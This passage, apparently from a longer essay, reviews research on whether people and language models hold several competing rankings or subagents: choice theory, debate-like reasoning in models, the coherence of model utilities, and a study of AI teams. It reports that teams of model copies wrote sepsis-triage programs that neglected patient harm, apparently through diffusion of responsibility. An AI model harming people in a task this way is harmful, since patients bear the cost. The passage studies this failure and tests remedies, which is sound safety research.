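In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) imagine an observer who knows what someone would choose from every possible menu, but not why. The observer can explain the choices with several rankings, as long as each choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain choices among N options.

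Suppose someone makes these choices among three options:

| Menu | Choice | Ranking that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A, C, B |
| B and C | B | B, C, A |
| A and C | C | B, C, A |
| All three | A | A, C, B |

Both rankings put second an option that the person does not choose from the full menu, such as C. One ranking starts with A and the other with B. If the person picks A or B, the ranking that starts with it explains the choice. If the person picks C, the menu must lack A or B, and C is the best option left in the ranking that starts with the missing one.

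There are 24 possible patterns of choice from these four menus. Only six fit a single ranking, but every one of the 24 fits some pair of rankings. Fitting two inner rankings to someone's choices among three options is therefore no evidence of two selves.

The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices is more informative when there are more options. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, almost all patterns of choice need N − 1 rankings, so it would be notable if two rankings explained someone's choices among fifty options. Even then, the rankings need not correspond to selves. In one of their examples, a diner chooses chicken over steak, but chooses steak when the menu also has frog's legs. Explaining these choices takes two rankings, but the diner may have only one goal, a good meal, and treat the frog's legs as a sign of a skilled cook.

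The number of rankings needed to explain a set of choices can be much too high or too low as an estimate of the number of competing agents. A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows one simple rule, but explaining those choices among 1,000 slices takes ten rankings. A voter who always picks the middle candidate may be balancing two opposed considerations, but explaining the choices among 10,000 candidates takes more than 9,400 rankings.

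In these explanations, one ranking decides each choice, but selves that combine their preferences are also hard to rule out. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that even a researcher who knows exactly how the selves combine their preferences typically can't test the theory without limiting the number of selves. In an earlier working paper, Ambrus and Rozen (2012) found that, under one further assumption, five selves for each inconsistency are generally enough to explain the choices.

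A theory of inner agents therefore has to limit their number and predict something new. May's explanation partly did this, because it accounted for both the existence and the direction of the students' circles.

### Reasoning that reads like a debate

Reasoning models provide another kind of evidence, because they write out long working before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary instruction-tuned models on the same 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. The study used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count signs of conversation in the working, such as a change of viewpoint or an objection to an earlier step.

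Kim and colleagues compared each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family, adjusting for the length of their written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 21 percentage points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. QwQ-32B's was about 38 points more likely to contain such a shift and about 29 points more likely to contain a conflict between perspectives. DeepSeek-R1 showed such behaviour more often on harder problems.

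Gemini also divided the working into voices and described each one's personality and expertise. In one chemistry problem it identified five, including a sceptical checker. Kim and colleagues tested this method on transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the real numbers, and it matched 82 percent of the text to the right speaker when there were two and 69 percent when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test can't measure how often the method finds several voices in one person thinking aloud.

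Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation improves reasoning by altering the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified a pattern of activity that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. They strengthened or reversed this pattern while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, each of which required combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

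Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. Strengthening it also produced more shifts and conflicts of perspective, but it made the model check its results much more often, which a single reasoner could do without debate. In their statistical analysis, Kim and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the improvement to checking and similar strategies. The analysis doesn't identify the cause of the rest, so it need not be a debate between voices.

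They also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on these puzzles. Nine-tenths of the reward was for a correct answer and one-tenth for the correct format, with none for conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, while questions and conflicts of perspective became more common. By step 120 the model was writing "we", and Gemini identified two distinct voices. After about step 160, the model learned to reach answers with fewer shifts of perspective.

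In a related test, Kim and colleagues first trained models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems, then trained them with rewards. After 40 steps of reward training, the Qwen model that had imitated dialogues reached about 38 percent accuracy, compared with 28 percent for the one that had imitated monologues. For a small Llama model, the accuracies after 150 steps were 40 percent with dialogues and 18 percent with monologues. But a Qwen model without either kind of imitation training eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one.

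These experiments are good evidence that debate-like reasoning helps models solve problems, but much weaker evidence that the voices have rival goals. An arithmetic puzzle has a correct answer, and once one voice finds it, the others have no reason to keep arguing for a different one. The voices are therefore more like specialists, such as the agents that judged height and width in Minsky's water jar example. No voice can hide what it writes from the others, because the model reads all the earlier text before it continues.

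Tasks without a correct answer provide better candidates for rival goals. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about flinging hatred into a fire, Gemini identified seven voices. One proposed more striking wording, while another objected to ideas that weren't in the original. More information would not settle how much accuracy to give up for better style. But a single editor also weighs style against accuracy, and both voices serve the user's request.

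A voice would look more like a subagent if it appeared in many unrelated tasks and always favoured the same kind of outcome. Kim and colleagues did not test for this. They take no position on whether the model's reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or a single mind simulating a discussion.

### How orderly models' preferences are

Other researchers have found that models' choices resemble those of a single agent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues explain that they asked each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order. They then looked for a single utility scale that would fit all of a model's answers:

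P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies at random, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half the time. If x's average utility is higher by the value of the square root, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

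For GPT-4o, the fitted scale predicted 92 percent of choices that Mazeika and colleagues had not used to fit it, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. The scale generally fitted more capable models better. In the largest models, preferences among three sampled options were circular less than 1 percent of the time, whereas coin tosses would make them circular a quarter of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the larger models' internal activity.

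A model with orderly preferences could still contain subagents, since adding utilities or pooling probabilities can produce a consistent order from subagents that disagree. But orderly preferences are evidence against some arrangements. Subagents with varied rankings that voted by majority would probably produce more cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they took turns at random, the model would often change its answer, but GPT-4o gave its more common answer about 90 percent of the time on average.

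Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, dispute these findings. They report that the main results do not replicate when a model can answer that it is indifferent. They also found that trivial changes to a survey's format, such as reversing the order of the answers, often changed models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries.

Indifference can still appear in forced choices as a tie on the fitted scale. If an indifferent model always picks the first option, asking the question in both orders gives each outcome half the answers. A model with conflicting preferences would produce the same average if the order of the options determined which preference prevailed, so forced choices can't distinguish indifference from conflict.

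Studies from 2026 find that models can rank outcomes consistently in some settings, but with limits. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models score between 0.957 and 1.000 on a measure of transitivity, where 1 means no circular preferences. But the models violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In studies of individual choice, this condition usually means that adding an option should not change how someone chooses between the others. The diner who switched to steak because of the frog's legs also violated it.

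Numerical judgments are less consistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, study systems that ask a model to estimate a person's preferences as numbers, such as how much the person would pay for something. They tested six models on examples about flights, apartments and hotels, and no single utility function could reproduce the models' answers. Because the models were judging someone else's preferences, these results are only weak evidence about whether a model's own goals conflict.

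A model's preferences may also be consistent but have little effect on what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility scales to seven models and predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Independent judges compared the model's work for outcomes it ranked high with its work for outcomes it ranked low.

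The judges preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome only 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because the judges preferred work done after a direct appeal for effort to work done under the usual instructions in 76.8 percent of comparisons. So a model's ranking of outcomes may not work as a goal, at least when the model is writing. This also makes it harder to treat the ranking as a subagent, because a subagent's preferences should affect what the whole model does.

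### Whether several rankings fit better than one

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the idea of inner rankings more directly. Seven models compared 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks, comparing cities by population and isotopes by half-life, had correct answers. In the other two, the models judged which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should sacrifice.

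Chawla and colleagues first tested whether the models' choices fit a single ranking with random errors. If a model with such a ranking prefers A to B 70 percent of the time and B to C 80 percent of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 80 percent of the time. The models violated this condition more than chance could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

However, the test assumes equally large errors for every item. The scale that Mazeika and colleagues used allows some items to be noisier than others, so choices that fit the scale can fail the test even though the average utilities form a single order. But the scale can't produce cycles of majority choices, and Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. One model usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the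 athlete.

They then fitted a model with up to five rankings, in which a ranking drawn at random decides each comparison, with some noise in the choice. In most cases it predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did. This is stronger evidence than an after-the-fact explanation, because the theory limits the number of rankings and must predict new comparisons.

But the extra rankings also appeared in the factual tasks. One of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings of 50 American cities by population put Denver third, and another 41st. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. They think the rankings in the moral task represent different values, but have not independently confirmed this. They claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings. Their method also does not model the effects of question wording or order, so some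 of the rankings could reflect those instead.

Wasson, Song and colleagues reached a different result with moral choices in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026). They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using scenarios that violated different moral principles. Each model judged 12 sets of comparisons, six in each order, for a total of 60.

| Explanation | Sets that fitted |
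|---|---|
| One ranking, which the model follows at least half the time on each pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, which the model follows at least 90 percent of the time on each pair | 8 of 60 |
| A random choice among several rankings | 13 of 60 |

A mixture of several rankings did worse here than a single ranking, partly because it faced a stricter test than the first test for a single ranking. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C only 60 percent of the time. The single ranking A, B, C passes the first test, but no mixture of rankings fits these choices. At least 80 percent of the rankings in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C.

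The results also varied with details that should not matter. Reversing the order of the options changed the model's ranking, or whether it had one, in 26 of 30 cases. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have an orderly ranking that also fitted a mixture of rankings. Google's Gemini was one of the four, even though a mixture had fitted none of its separate sets.

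Averaging can therefore make a model's preferences look more orderly than its individual answers are. This weakens the evidence that models have a single stable set of values, including results that combine answers from both orders of a question, but it doesn't show that competing agents caused the differences between answers. Wasson and colleagues also tested the models without letting them reason first, and reasoning might have made their answers more consistent.

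The number of rankings needed may also depend on the model. In Chawla and colleagues' study, Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral task and both factual tasks, while the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B needed about two for the moral task. But the largest model they tested, Qwen 3.6 35B, needed nearly three for the moral task, so their results don't establish that larger models are more unified.

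### Influences as voters

Chawla and colleagues suggest that models have several rankings because they learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from feedback by many people. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues had already compared people to language models in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). In their theory, a person decides by completing a pattern. The brain uses what the person remembers and perceives to produce a likely continuation, much as a language model continues a text.

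The theory has to explain where a person's preferences come from instead of taking them as given. Leibo and colleagues treat a person's choice as a social choice that combines the influences on that person, and they apply Arrow's theorem to it.

Independence may be the easiest of Arrow's conditions for such a person to give up, because the theory already makes behaviour depend on context. People act differently with friends, with family and at the office. A change of context may also bring different influences to mind, which changes the list of voters that Arrow's theorem takes as fixed.

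An influence can rank options without being an agent. A grandmother's advice, for example, may favour one job over another, but it has no goal of its own. As with Doyle's tiny attitudes, the theorem requires only rankings, so it can apply to a person or a language model that contains no competing agents.

### Teams of models that act as one

Some systems contain several agents by design. In 2023 Mingchen Zhuge, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues described natural-language-based societies of mind, in which up to 129 language models and other neural networks solve problems together. The members communicate in ordinary language, which Minsky's agencies could not do. Zhuge and colleagues asked whether such a society should be a monarchy or a democracy, much as Doyle had compared a mind's architecture to a system of government.

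A team can behave differently from its members even if they have no rival goals. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. In one task, the agent or team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Every patient with sepsis whom the program missed would die. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

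No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of those cases would have cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. Staying within the budget meant treating at most 14 patients, and so missing at least half of the cases. A second task, recommending news articles, had a similar conflict between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers could not talk to one another. The next table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the teams' average safety score and a single agent's.

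| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | between −12 and −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | between −12 and −17 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so neither a model's ability nor its behaviour on one task reliably predicts how safely a team of its copies will act.

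Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix the harm. On the sepsis task, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on average across the models. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points, so they account for 84 percent of the original difference.

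This analysis can't prove that the three behaviours caused the difference, because runs with more testing may have differed in other ways. The model that read the records also knew each run's final result, although it had to support its findings with quotations. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including group chats and having agents review each other's work, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy combined this with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, it brought teams near the top of the range for single agents, including those with extra safety instructions.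 But on the news task, teams of Opus 4.6 were still about 8 points behind.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested similar remedies on teams that wrote consulting proposals. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above that of a single agent, and adding both the lead and a safety document worked best. They tested only Anthropic's Claude models, so other companies' models might respond differently.

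The sepsis teams could produce a program that each member, working alone, would probably have rejected. If the members did prefer a safer program, the result went against a unanimous preference. Each member worked on only one part of the program, much as the foraging animal's drives voted on three projects separately. The members never compared complete programs, so no voting paradox was involved.

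Like one of Doyle and Wellman's petty dictators, the safety lead has authority over a single subject. This works in a team of copies because the copies broadly agree about what safety requires and only need someone to act on it. Subagents with rival goals would first have to agree on what the lead should protect.
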